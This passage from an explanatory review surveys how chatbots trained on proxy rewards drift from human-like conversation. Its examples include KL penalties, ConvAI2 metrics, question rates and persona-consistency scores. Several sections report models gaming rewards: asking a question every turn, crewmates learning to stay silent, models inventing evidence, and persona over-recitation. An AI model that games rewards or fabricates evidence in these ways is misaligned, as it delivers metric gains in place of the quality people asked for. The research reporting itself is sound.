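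- positive sentiment in the person's messages, judged by a program that predicts emojis
- a change from negative to positive sentiment during the chat
- laughter, counted as the number of times the person typed "ha"
- the number of words the person typed
- the length of the conversation
- similarity in meaning between the person's message and the chatbot's reply
- questions from the chatbot, with half a point for a question word and half for a question mark

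The chatbot can earn the last of these without any cooperation from the person. When Jaques and colleagues trained a chatbot on the combined reward with no other constraint, it asked a question every turn and filled every message to the limit of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). One of its questions was "where did you say to me?", which receives the maximum score under the rule.

Some of the nonsense may have come from bad estimates of the reward rather than from the reward itself. The training method, Q-learning, estimates how much future reward each possible next word will bring. It tends to overestimate the reward for words that are rare in the data, and a chatbot learning from a fixed dataset can't correct those estimates by trying the words.

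Jaques and colleagues then added a KL penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, using the form derived earlier for tilting. They had 90 crowdworkers chat with the resulting chatbots and rate them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so totals could range from 5 to 35. The chatbot without the penalty scored 11.9, although its five ratings as printed add up to 10.9. Three versions with the penalty scored between 14.0 and 14.7.

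The penalised chatbots wrote much more plausible English, but they also became strikingly cheerful. In one sample, a user asks what's up and the chatbot's reply includes "i'm so happy that you're not alone". The researchers had not explicitly rewarded politeness or support. They noticed the change afterwards and wrote metrics to count phrases such as "have a great day". They suggest that cheerful replies had drawn positive reactions from people in the training data.

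According to a footnote in the 2019 paper, people gave the trained chatbots more of the rewarded reactions than they gave the original chatbot, but did not rate the trained ones higher for quality. The follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), used about three times as much data and presented the comparison. The last column below shows how strongly people reacted in the ways the reward favoured, on a scale where zero is average.

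| Chatbot | Total rating | Diversity rating | Rewarded reactions from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no reinforcement learning | 16.0 | 4.1 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning with a KL penalty | 12.2 | 2.7 | 0.10 |
| Q-learning without a penalty | 8.7 | 1.2 | 0.01 |

The penalty prevented about half of the damage. Even with it, people showed more of the rewarded reactions but gave the chatbot lower ratings, as expected with over-optimisation. The small amount of data may also have contributed. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the chatbots settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in the recorded data, which would explain why they repeated themselves. A version rewarded only for avoiding repetition scored 15.5, close to the original. The raters judged the quality of the conversation, which is related to human-likeness but not the same.

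### Distance and direction

In both experiments, the starting model sounded human, but the reward did nothing to maintain this. Agents kept sounding human to the extent that something else preserved it, such as a fixed English-speaking partner, regular training on human text or a KL penalty.

The penalty preserves some human features much better than others. To use invented numbers, if the original chatbot uses a cheerful phrase in 10% of its lines and training raises this to 50%, leaving the other lines in their old proportions, the KL divergence is about 0.5 nats per line. If half of the lines instead become a piece of gibberish that the original would write once in a billion lines, the divergence is about 9.7 nats per line. The penalty therefore discourages gibberish much more than it discourages exaggerating an existing habit, even when the exaggeration is large enough for anyone to notice.

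The penalty limits how far the simulator moves from the starting model, but the reward determines the direction. If the starting model is already too cheerful, the penalty also discourages changes that would make it more human-like.

### Self-play with newer models

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had language models play Lewis and colleagues' game against themselves and repeatedly fine-tuned them on a filtered set of the resulting games. Scores rose 14- to 17-fold in self-play, but only 2.5- to 6-fold with human partners. Both improvements are large, but self-play overstates the gain.

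Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the game and five other negotiation and scheduling tasks, again rewarding only the outcome. Its average result in the game rose from 0.583 to 0.656 on a scale from 0 to 1, about level with GPT-4.1. As a buyer, it opened below its target price 78% of the time, up from 3% before training. A good negotiating agent should do this, but anyone using such a model to simulate ordinary buyers would need to check how often real buyers do it.

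The 2017 breakdown can recur in newer models. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes training models to play a version of *Among Us*, in which a team of "crewmates" must discuss what they have seen and vote out a hidden impostor. When the KL penalty was too weak, the models began producing random tokens instead of English within a few rounds of training.

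Training all the crewmates together caused a different problem. They sometimes learned to stay silent, so that only the impostor spoke, and then to vote out whoever had spoken. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail against an impostor who knew the trick or alongside a teammate who did not. Sarkar and colleagues fixed this by keeping one crewmate fixed, much the same solution as in 2017. The final models spoke English and often accused the right player, but they sometimes invented the evidence. The reward did not require them to be truthful, and the penalty only kept their language close to the original model's.

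Sullivan and Koller (2026) offer a theory of such drift in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They study models that write out their reasoning before answering, not dialogue, but the structure is similar because the reward depends only on the final answer. They define drift as the KL divergence D(P‖Q) from human language P to the model's language Q, averaged over prompts. They prove that training on the reward alone allows unlimited drift, whereas supervised training on a fixed dataset keeps it bounded.

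The proof shows only that drift can happen. To see when it does, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems and measured how well other models could guess the final answer from part of the written reasoning. For two of the three, reinforcement learning produced reasoning that was harder to follow than supervised training did. For the third, which could already solve many of the problems, there was almost no difference. They conclude that language drifts mainly when a model has to discover new behaviour to earn the reward. If the same is true of dialogue, a simulator built on a fluent modern chatbot may be less likely to drift into gibberish, because it can often earn more reward by doing more of something it already does, and the result will still read as normal English.

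Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their definition of drift counts changes in the answers as well as in the wording, so the proof does not mean that good results require less readable language. People sometimes get problems wrong, so a model that was always right would have infinite drift even if it wrote perfect English.

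## The ConvAI2 contest and a test of how many questions a bot should ask

ConvAI2 was a chatbot contest that ended at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2018. Unlike the rewards for good deals and cheerful partners, its metrics compared a chatbot directly with human replies. But the people who talked to the chatbots still preferred a different one from the chatbot that scored best on those metrics.

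Twenty-three teams entered chatbots that had to play a PersonaChat character. Dinan and colleagues, who organised the contest, first scored them on 1,015 dialogues that the teams had not seen, using perplexity, hits@1 and F1. Teams could choose which metrics to compete on, and a team's best rank on any of them decided its place. The top seven qualified for human evaluation, and six took part. Crowdworkers had 100 short chats with each chatbot and rated from 1 to 4 how much they enjoyed talking to it.

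| Chatbot | Perplexity (lower is better) | Hits@1 | F1 | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | – | 17.1 | 17.77 | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 16.28 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | – | 64.8 | – | 2.44 |
| Organisers' retrieval baseline | – | 55.2 | 11.9 | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.94 | 13.8 | 16.91 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 29.01 | – | 16.01 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | – | 18.39 | 1.60 |
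| Human | – | – | – | 3.48 |

The team from the AI company Hugging Face won on every automatic metric, mostly by a wide margin. Lost in Conversation came sixth on those metrics and then won the contest. ADAPT Centre had the second-best F1 score, but people enjoyed its chatbot least. The baseline, which picks ready-made replies from a list, had the lowest F1 in the table, but people rated it higher than three of the finalists.

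The metrics had some value, since Hugging Face came second with the human judges. Dinan and colleagues say the contest produced too little data to measure properly how the metrics correlate with human judgements. Human ratings have problems too. The organisers also invited volunteers to chat with the bots on Facebook Messenger and Telegram. One volunteer typed little except "Bye" and gave the chatbot five out of five. So many of the chats were senseless or offensive that the organisers threw out all of the volunteers' ratings.

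### The nonsense reply

F1 measures the word overlap between the chatbot's reply and the human's. If no word occurs twice in either reply, F1 equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two replies. Word order and meaning don't affect the score.

During the contest, Dinan and colleagues found that a program that always replied "i am you to do and your is like", a string of common words from the training data, would score 19.6, just above Hugging Face's 19.5. Suppose someone asks "What do you do for fun?" and the human in the test data answered "i like to bake bread with my son". The nonsense line shares three words with that answer ("i", "like" and "to"), so it scores 6/17, or 0.35. A good answer such as "Mostly gardening, when it stops raining" scores zero because it shares no words with the human's.

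The nonsense line shows a different fault from the one in the leaderboard. A metric fails as a ranking if it puts finished systems in a different order from the one people would choose, as F1 did with ADAPT Centre. It fails as a target if raising it doesn't bring the improvement it was supposed to measure, and the nonsense line shows that F1 can fail this way too. A metric that ranks systems well could still fail as a target. If every chatbot in a comparison writes real sentences, word overlap might rank them sensibly, but a program that searches for high-scoring replies need not write sentences at all. However, the organisers built their line by hand, so it proves only that such replies exist, and training might not find them.

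*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) proposes a partial fix called Rare F1, which counts only words that are rare in the dataset. The nonsense line should score close to zero on Rare F1 because all its words are common. The answer about gardening would still score zero, because the fix doesn't help good replies that differ from the recorded one.

Hits@1 also rewarded word overlap. Real replies often share words with the message they answer, so a model can find many of them by looking for shared words. To test for this, Dinan and colleagues added the partner's last message to the list of candidate replies. It had the most overlap possible, but people very rarely repeat a message word for word. Most of the chatbots scored lower with it there, which suggests that they relied too much on overlap. Hugging Face's chatbot was the least affected. It also did best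 when the organisers reworded the personas to remove words they shared with the dialogues, so word matching probably accounts for little of its lead.

### Why people preferred the other chatbot

Dinan and colleagues first looked at repetition, but it didn't explain the result. Lost in Conversation repeated three-word phrases more than four times as often as Hugging Face did, and only 86% of its replies were unique across all its chats, compared with 97% for Hugging Face and 99% for humans. The organisers suspect that these counts were no longer informative because many teams had already optimised them, for example by blocking repeated phrases. A chatbot could still repeat an idea in different words, such as "i like watching horror" and then "i love watching scary movies", with little effect on these counts.

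The organisers then re-rated a sample of chats without knowing which chatbot had produced them. Both annotators preferred Lost in Conversation, and a common complaint about Hugging Face's chatbot was that it asked too many questions. In its 100 chats, it started a reply with a question word such as "what" or "how" 107 times, while humans did so 12 times.

None of the three automatic metrics could detect this. They score one reply or one word at a time, and the preceding conversation is always between two humans. A question may be a good next line in each of those conversations, but the metrics are never tested on a conversation in which the chatbot has already asked five.

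Hugging Face also trained its chatbot on a task very close to the hits@1 test. In *TransferTransfo*, Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019) describe training it both to predict human replies and to distinguish the real next reply from a few random alternatives. When chatting, it generated several candidates and ranked them partly by its estimate of how likely each was to be the real reply. Giving this estimate more weight kept the replies closer to the persona but made them less varied. Wolf and colleagues don't report whether it affected how many questions the chatbot asked.

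*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) later showed new crowdworkers pairs of the contest's chats and asked which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long conversation. The crowdworkers chose Lost in Conversation over Hugging Face 54% of the time. When each chatbot instead talked to a copy of itself, they chose Lost in Conversation 81% of the time. Hugging Face's conversations with itself quickly degenerated, and it lost to every other chatbot in the comparison, including the retrieval baseline. A model can therefore hold a passable conversation with a person and still be a poor choice for writing both sides of a conversation.

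### Changing one feature at a time

Dinan and colleagues call their conclusion about questions tentative. The two chatbots also differed in their training data, so the contest can't isolate the effect of questions. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues ran something closer to a dose-response experiment, which compares the effects of different amounts of a treatment. They built one small chatbot and varied how much it repeated itself, how specific its words were, how closely it followed its partner's last message and how often it asked questions.

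The researchers tested 28 versions, each with more than 100 crowdworkers, who chatted for six turns and then rated the chatbot. To measure engagingness, the researchers asked the same question about enjoyment as ConvAI2. To measure humanness, they asked the workers to rate whether they had been talking to a bot or a person, from 1 ("definitely a bot") to 4 ("definitely a human"). The scores below are statistically corrected for harsh and lenient raters, and each has an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of about 0.1.

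See and colleagues controlled repetition, specificity and relatedness with weighted decoding, which changes how the chatbot chooses words without retraining it. Each possible next word w gets the score

ln P(w) + λ f(w),

where P(w) is the model's probability for the word, f(w) measures the feature and λ is the weight the researchers choose. This multiplies the word's probability by exp(λ f(w)), so it amounts to tilting one word at a time. For repetition, f(w) is 1 if the word would complete a pair of words that the chatbot has already used in an earlier message, and λ is negative.

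| Weight on repeated word pairs | Share of word pairs repeated | Engagingness | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9% | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| −0.5 | 19.7% | 2.54 | 2.13 |
| −1.25 | 4.6% | 2.82 | 2.27 |
| −3.5 | 0.8% | 2.93 | 2.43 |
| −∞ (never allowed) | 0% | 2.87 | 2.32 |
| Human | 4.7% | 3.04 | 3.35 |

Most of the improvement came from bringing repetition down to the human level. Both ratings peaked slightly below that level, although the last three versions are too close to rank with confidence. Engagingness rose by more than 0.6, even though the model's perplexity was the same in all five versions, since weighted decoding doesn't change its underlying predictions. Part of the gain may have come from asking fewer questions. Questions reuse word pairs such as "do you", so a weight of −3.5 also cut the share of replies containing a question from 81% to 49%.

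For specificity, f(w) is the word's rarity on a scale from 0 to 1. All these versions also had a repetition penalty.

| Weight on rare words | Average rarity | Engagingness | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.11 | 2.41 | 2.15 |
| −4 | 0.15 | 2.76 | 2.36 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 2.82 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 2.96 | 2.44 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 2.39 | 1.80 |
| Human | 0.21 | 3.04 | 3.35 |

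Here both ratings peaked at the human level of word rarity. The fall at a weight of 8 is much too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that people dislike rare words themselves, because at high weights the chatbot also wrote broken sentences and its fluency rating dropped from 3.53 to 2.54.

Adding a control to make replies more related to the partner's last message never helped. Without it, the chatbot was already near the human level of similarity and scored 2.97 for engagingness. Setting the control's weight to 5, 10 and 13 lowered the score to 2.83, 2.42 and 2.06. At a weight of 11, the chatbot produced a list of drinks when asked about going out for coffee. See and colleagues had read 100 sample replies beforehand and expected the weight of 5 to be an improvement, because that version seemed less likely to ignore its partner, but the crowdworkers rated it a slightly worse listener.

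### How many questions to ask

Weighted decoding was a poor way to control how often the chatbot asked questions, and a strong weight could produce replies such as "Who? When? How?". See and colleagues instead retrained the chatbot on examples in 11 groups. The share of replies containing a question mark rose from 0% in the first group to 100% in the last, in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers gave the chatbot each example's group number, and it learned to ask questions at the matching rate. They could then set a rate for a whole chat without choosing which replies would contain questions.

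| Replies containing a question | Engagingness | Humanness |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.84 | 2.46 |
| 17.3% | 2.88 | 2.46 |
| 48.9% | 2.88 | 2.40 |
| 65.7% | 2.99 | 2.35 |
| 79.7% | 2.87 | 2.35 |
| 99.5% | 2.74 | 2.19 |
| Human: 28.8% | 3.04 | 3.35 |

People enjoyed the chatbot most when it asked questions in about two-thirds of its replies, more than twice the human rate. It seemed most human at the two lowest question rates tested. A developer who tuned a simulator for enjoyment would therefore have made it ask far more questions than people do and seem, if anything, slightly less human.

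This is better evidence about over-optimisation than the contest's final ranking, because the same chatbot got different ratings as its question rate changed. Fluency stayed between 3.42 and 3.54 throughout, so broken sentences can't explain the pattern. If the question rate were the target, the best score would be 100%, and the version closest to that had the lowest rating in both columns. See and colleagues chose the rates themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that an optimiser would go that far. But the unconstrained chatbot that Jaques and colleagues rewarded for questions did ask one every turn.

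The differences are small, however. Neighbouring rows could easily differ by chance, and even the falls from the highest rating to the lowest are only about a quarter of a point, with an uncertainty of about 0.1 on each score. No version came close to the human rate of 28.8%, so the experiment can't show whether humanness peaks there. To reach 99.5%, See and colleagues had to loosen the repetition penalty, and the share of repeated word pairs rose from 1.3% to 7.6%, which may explain some of the last drop. Every version scored far below humans for humanness, so the number of questions was only a small part of what made the chatbot seem less human.

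Li and colleagues had crowdworkers compare some of the same chats in pairs. The crowdworkers preferred the version that asked questions in 65.7% of its replies to the version with only the repetition penalty, by 58% to 42%. But they preferred the version with human-level specificity to the question-heavy one, by 59% to 41%, although the two had almost identical engagingness scores in See and colleagues' study.

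The human score for engagingness may be too low. In a blog post about the experiment, See suggests that people who chat for money, using invented personas, are less engaging than people who chat for fun, though the team did not test this. PersonaChat players are also told to get to know each other, which invites questions. See and colleagues found that when nearly every reply contained a question, only 11.9% of raters said the chatbot asked too many questions, and they warn that people may be less patient in ordinary conversation. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that some users of Chirpy, a social chatbot built at the university, complained to it about asking too many questions.

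## Rewarding replies that entail the persona

Early persona chatbots often contradicted themselves. One that had been told it drove a Honda might say it had no car, so researchers had good reason to reward consistency with the persona. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this with reinforcement learning in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*. They also tested the parts of their reward separately, which shows what a reward for entailment does on its own.

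### A reward with two parts

Their generator was a small neural network that read the persona and the partner's message and wrote a reply. For the consistency reward, a classifier trained on Dialogue NLI compared each reply with every persona fact:

R₂ = maxᵢ Eᵢ − maxⱼ Cⱼ

Here Eᵢ is the classifier's confidence that the reply entails fact i, and Cⱼ is its confidence that the reply contradicts fact j. The reward is about 1 for a reply that clearly entails one fact and contradicts none, about −1 for a clear contradiction, and about 0 for a neutral reply such as "How are you?"

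The other part, R₁, rewarded naturalness. A second classifier learned to tell human replies from the generator's, and R₁ was its estimate of the probability that a person had written the reply. Song and colleagues kept retraining this classifier as the generator changed, a method known as adversarial training. The total reward was

R = λR₁ + (1 − λ)R₂, with λ = 0.4.

They also kept training the generator on human replies, because training on the rewards alone was unstable.

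Song and colleagues evaluated the generator with a different classifier from the one used to train it. A reply counted as entailment if it entailed at least one persona fact, and as contradiction if it contradicted a fact and entailed none. By this measure, 48% of the human replies in PersonaChat were entailments and 1.16% were contradictions. The rest were neutral, which the researchers consider plausible because greetings and questions rarely involve a persona.

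### What the entailment reward did alone

The consistency classifier in the table below is a version of BERT, a Google language model. "Distinct word pairs" is the number of different two-word sequences per 10,000 that the generator wrote, so a low number means repetitive replies.

| Training | Entailment | Contradiction | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator with no reward | 13.23% | 12.08% | 34.5 | 823 |
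| Naturalness reward only | 14.01% | 11.32% | 32.3 | 1,078 |
| Consistency reward only | 17.13% | 7.19% | 41.3 | 517 |
| Both rewards | 19.07% | 5.56% | 29.9 | 1,275 |
| Human replies | 48.00% | 1.16% | – | – |

The consistency reward cut contradictions by 40%, but the generator became worse at predicting human replies. The variety of its word pairs fell by 37%, and its replies became less similar in meaning to the ones people had given.

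The generator's entailment rate was still only about a third of the human level, so it had not overshot and was becoming more like people on the rewarded feature. It got worse on features that the reward left out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A developer who checked only whether the entailment rate had risen above the human level of 48% would have missed this decline.

A more accurate classifier would probably not have helped. Song and colleagues also tried a simpler classifier, which was right on 81% of test pairs, compared with 89% for BERT. With the simpler classifier, the entailment rate was almost the same, at 16.98%, and the replies lost slightly less variety, with 639 distinct word pairs.

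The main weakness of this evidence is that human judges rated the full system but not the separate versions, and perplexity and word variety are proxies too. The judges gave the full system 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.07 for an earlier model much like the unrewarded generator. They were told to give zero to any reply that contradicted the persona, so some of this gain reflects consistency itself.

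### Why the naturalness classifier helped

If the naturalness classifier sees equal numbers of human and generated replies, the best estimate it can give for a reply y is

P(y) / [P(y) + Q(y)],

where P(y) is how often people write that reply and Q(y) is how often the generator does. Suppose people write "i love my dog" once in 1,000 replies and the generator writes it once in ten. The estimate is then about 1%, so the phrase earns almost no naturalness reward. Unlike a KL penalty, the classifier compares the generator with people directly, and it lowers the reward for whatever the generator currently overuses.

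The two rewards together also produced more entailment than the consistency reward alone. One possible reason is that human replies entail the persona more often than the generator's did, so imitating people pushed the rate up. Another is that the evaluation classifier detects entailment more easily in well-formed sentences.

However, the classifier is given only the reply, not the message before it, so a natural sentence that answers the wrong question can still score well. The weights also favour entailment too heavily to prevent overshoot. With λ at 0.4, a neutral reply receives at most about 0.4, even if nobody could tell it from a human one, whereas a reply that clearly entails a fact and contradicts none receives at least about 0.6, even if the classifier rates it as certainly machine-written. A generator that fully maximised this reward would therefore stop writing neutral replies,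 which make up about half of human replies. Song and colleagues' generator stayed far below the human level, probably because it was a weak model and the training on human replies held it back.

### A stronger model trained on consistency alone

In *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020) ran a similar experiment on Hugging Face's ConvAI2 model. Their consistency reward averaged the entailment probability over all persona facts and subtracted twice the average contradiction probability. When they trained on this reward alone, a chatbot whose persona liked hunting answered both "how are you doing?" and a question about hobbies by repeating the word "hunting". Another, playing an aircraft mechanic, kept saying that it fixed airplanes. Mesgar and colleagues write that this repetition makes the agent look "nagging and self-centered".

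The full reward added terms for similarity to the partner's message, fluency and avoiding repeated words. The table compares it with two of the individual rewards.

| Reward | Fact–reply pairs with entailment | Repeated words | F1 against human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency only | 34.0% | 36.2% | 16.3 |
| Fluency only | 0.5% | 12.2% | 12.8 |
| All four | 14.1% | 9.6% | 20.8 |

Rewarding only fluency caused the opposite problem. The chatbot almost never mentioned its persona, since saying nothing specific is the safest way to write a probable sentence.

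These entailment rates count each pair of a persona fact and a reply separately, so they are not comparable with Song and colleagues' 48%. A reply that entails one of five facts counts as 20%. Each persona had four or five facts, so a rate of 34% means the average reply entailed about one and a half of them.

Mesgar and colleagues tried about 30 combinations of weights for their full reward and kept the one with the highest F1 on held-out human dialogues. F1 is a poor target, as the nonsense line in ConvAI2 showed, but here it helped rule out the worst combinations. Human judges found 52.7% of the resulting chatbot's replies consistent with its persona, up from 43.7% before reinforcement learning. They also rated its replies slightly more plausible, at 3.50 out of 5 compared with 3.33.

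### The C score

Most later papers on persona chatbots report a metric called the C score, which Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning*. A classifier compares a line u with each persona fact pⱼ and gives 1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradiction. The C score is the sum:

C(u) = Σⱼ NLI(u, pⱼ).

For example, an invented persona has four facts: "I work at a bakery", "I have two dogs", "I love horror films" and "I am a vegetarian". The partner has just said that they are nervous about an exam.

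| Line | Entailments | Contradictions | C score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You'll be fine! What's it on?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Walking my two dogs always calms me down." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "I'm a baker with two dogs, I love horror films and I just had a steak." | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| "I'm a vegetarian baker with two dogs and I love horror films." | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The most considerate reply scores lowest, and the reply that recites the whole persona scores highest. Song and colleagues' reward used only the highest entailment confidence, so a second fact would have added almost nothing. Summing the scores rewards every extra fact. It also lets entailments offset contradictions, as Jun and Lee (2025) point out in *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*. In their example, a reply with three entailments and one contradiction scores 2, while a reply with one entailment and no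 contradictions scores 1.

Human replies in Lin and colleagues' test averaged 0.33, or about one net entailment every three replies. This is hard to reconcile with the 48% in Song and colleagues' paper, although both figures come from PersonaChat. If 48% of replies entail at least one persona fact, replies must average at least 0.48 entailments. Either contradictions cancelled out many of these, or the two classifiers differed in what they counted as an entailment. A human score is therefore a reliable benchmark for a simulator only if the same classifier scores both.

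### Raising the score towards the human level

Lin and colleagues used meta-learning, which prepares a model to adapt quickly from a few examples, instead of training on the C score. Their model learned a persona from several of the speaker's dialogues, without seeing the list of facts. The best version had a C score of 0.20, compared with 0.07 for a model that was given the facts. Human raters also found it more consistent and slightly more fluent (3.19 against 3.05 out of 5), even though its perplexity was much worse (41.6 against 30.4). Higher perplexity therefore doesn't always mean worse replies, which is another reason for caution about Song and colleagues' ablation.

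*Learning to Customize Model Structures for Few-shot Dialogue Generation Tasks* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by a separate team, found a similar pattern. The model with the highest C score, 0.18, also had the highest human rating for quality. In both studies, the models scored below the human level, and in that range a higher score can be a real improvement.

A higher C score doesn't always come with replies closer to human ones. In *PersonaPKT* (Han, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the model with the highest C score, 0.28, had learned each persona from scratch using only that speaker's few dialogues. Its F1 against human replies was 9.4, while every other model scored above 16.

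Lee, Lee and Gan (2021), in *Generating Personalized Dialogue via Multi-Task Meta-Learning*, came closer to a dose-response experiment. They trained Lin and colleagues' model to write out the speaker's persona facts after reading the conversation, as well as to reply, and varied how much the added task counted relative to writing good replies. Three people rated 50 replies from each version for fluency and coherence, on a scale from −1 to 1.

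| Weight on the persona task | C score | Perplexity | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 41.8 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 40.4 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 43.3 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 52.4 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 57.1 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 77.3 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

These models adapted to each new persona using ten dialogues. With only five, the highest weight gave a C score of 0.50 and a fluency rating of 0.03.

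Lee and colleagues recommend a weight of 0.2. That version has a C score of 0.34, almost the same as the human score of 0.33 in Lin and colleagues' paper, and fluency drops sharply at higher scores. The comparison is rough because Lee and colleagues give no human score of their own, but it is reasonable because their rerun of the earlier model scored 0.19, close to the original 0.20.

The extra task probably dominated the training and left the model worse at writing replies. The C score probably also passed the human level, but that overshoot doesn't explain the loss of fluency, because a person who talks about themselves too much still speaks in proper sentences. A version that alternated between the two tasks avoided most of the damage, with a C score of 0.29, fluency of 0.89 and coherence of 0.33.

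### Scores well above the human level

Newer models score much higher. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation*, report a C score of 0.909 for a version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They trained it to prefer the human reply in PersonaChat to a reply that a model had written without seeing the persona, and used the C score on held-out dialogues to decide when to stop training. The score is nearly three times the human score of 0.33, although they used a different classifier and don't report a human score from it.

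On a scale from 1 to 3, two annotators rated the trained model 2.76 for fluency, up from 2.46 for the original Llama, and 2.49 for coherence, the same as the original. A very high C score therefore doesn't have to come with broken or irrelevant replies. The preferred reply in every training pair was written by a person, which may have kept the model's English fluent. But the other reply was written without the persona, so the model may also have learned that mentioning the persona makes a reply better.

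Much of the gap from the human level existed before this training. The original Llama scored 0.611, and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, scored 0.884 with two example dialogues in its prompt. Both models talked about the persona a great deal simply because the prompt gave them one, so optimising the C score did not cause their difference from people.

The ratings also don't measure whether the trained model sounds like a person. In one sample, the partner mentions having a dog, then says they live in Florida. The model replies that it loves Florida, adds that it has a dog named Pedro and asks whether the partner has any pets. Both annotators gave this reply full marks for fluency, coherence and persona consistency, even though the partner had already answered the question.

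Ratings of persona consistency are especially unlikely to catch overshoot. In *Score Before You Speak* (Saggar, Darling and colleagues, 2025), evaluators gave a reply 3 if it reflected the persona, 2 if it neither reflected nor contradicted it, and 1 if it contradicted it. A speaker who brings up their persona in every line would get a perfect score, while an ordinary question that doesn't reflect the persona would lose a point. Saggar and colleagues also treat a higher C score as better, without using the human level as an upper limit.

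Jun and Lee studied whole conversations in which language models wrote both speakers' lines. Average C scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.78 depending on the model and the personas. Mistral's Ministral-8B scored highest, when both speakers had personas made up of negative statements. With positive personas, the same model scored only 0.60, but contradictions made up a smaller share of all entailments and contradictions (5.8%, compared with 9.9%), and GPT-4o rated the conversations more coherent (4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.95). Jun and Lee conclude that the models overemphasised the negative personas. Because the personas themselves differed, the comparison can't show that this overemphasis lowered coherence, but anyone using C score to choose between the two sets of conversations would have picked the less coherent one.

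## BlenderBot 3 trained to express its persona

Annotators who read one reply at a time are unlikely to notice that a speaker keeps returning to the same few facts, because the repetition only shows over a whole conversation. Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained BlenderBot 3 in two ways to express its persona, then had people chat with the trained versions.

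The researchers started with the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3, Meta's open chatbot. Meta had already trained it on PersonaChat, but it still contradicted itself. In one chat, playing the role of a musician, it said it wasn't very good at guitar or piano, then said it had never learned an instrument because its parents were police officers.

### Rewards for recorded replies

Song and colleagues had rewarded replies that their model wrote during training. Shea and Yu instead used offline reinforcement learning, which rewards or punishes replies from an existing dataset. They took replies from PersonaChat that had already been compared with a persona fact in Dialogue NLI, added that fact to the speaker's persona, and removed any other facts that might conflict with it. A reply that entailed the added fact received +1, and a reply that contradicted it received −1. For example,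 if the persona liked hunting, a reply that called hunting a favourite hobby received +1. They discarded neutral replies, which would have received zero, and kept about 42,000 replies.

People had written all of these replies, so Shea and Yu saw no need to reward fluency separately. But without the neutral lines, every reply the training encouraged mentioned the persona. The training didn't teach the chatbot when to talk about something else, although Song and colleagues counted about half of human replies in PersonaChat as neutral. The reward therefore used persona mention as a proxy for good conversation.

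### GOLD and VaRMI

For a reply a in a situation s (the persona and the conversation so far), each training step changes the model in proportion to

w × R × ∇ ln π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the model's probability for the reply, and ∇ ln π(a|s) is the direction of change that makes the reply more likely. R is the reward, and a reward of −1 reverses the change. The weight w corrects for training on replies that people wrote, which appear in the data at different frequencies than the model would produce them. The standard correction is π(a|s) divided by the probability that a person would write the reply, but nobody knows that probability.

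GOLD, an existing algorithm, assumes that this human probability is the same for every reply, which leaves w = π(a|s). VaRMI, which Shea and Yu introduced, assumes that a model already trained on human chats gives good replies about the same probability as people do. It therefore sets w to 1 for rewarded replies and keeps w = π(a|s) for punished ones. The table shows the effect with invented probabilities.

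| Reply | Model's probability | w × R under GOLD | w × R under VaRMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entails a fact, likely | 0.2 | +0.2 | +1 |
| Entails a fact, unlikely | 0.002 | +0.002 | +1 |
| Contradicts a fact, likely | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Contradicts a fact, unlikely | 0.002 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

VaRMI amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on replies that mention the persona, plus a penalty for contradictions that the model might actually produce. GOLD mostly strengthens persona mentions that the model already favours. (In practice, Shea and Yu set a minimum weight, because very small weights slowed the training.)

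### What 90 people thought

Shea and Yu recruited 90 people, mostly college students, and assigned 30 to each bot. Each person chatted for at least seven turns, then saw the bot's persona and rated the conversation from 1 to 5 for quality and for how well the bot had represented its persona. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Bot | Quality | Consistency with persona |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 3.20 (1.03) | 3.67 (1.32) |
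| Trained with GOLD | 2.77 (1.17) | 4.30 (0.84) |
| Trained with VaRMI | 3.33 (0.99) | 3.97 (1.01) |

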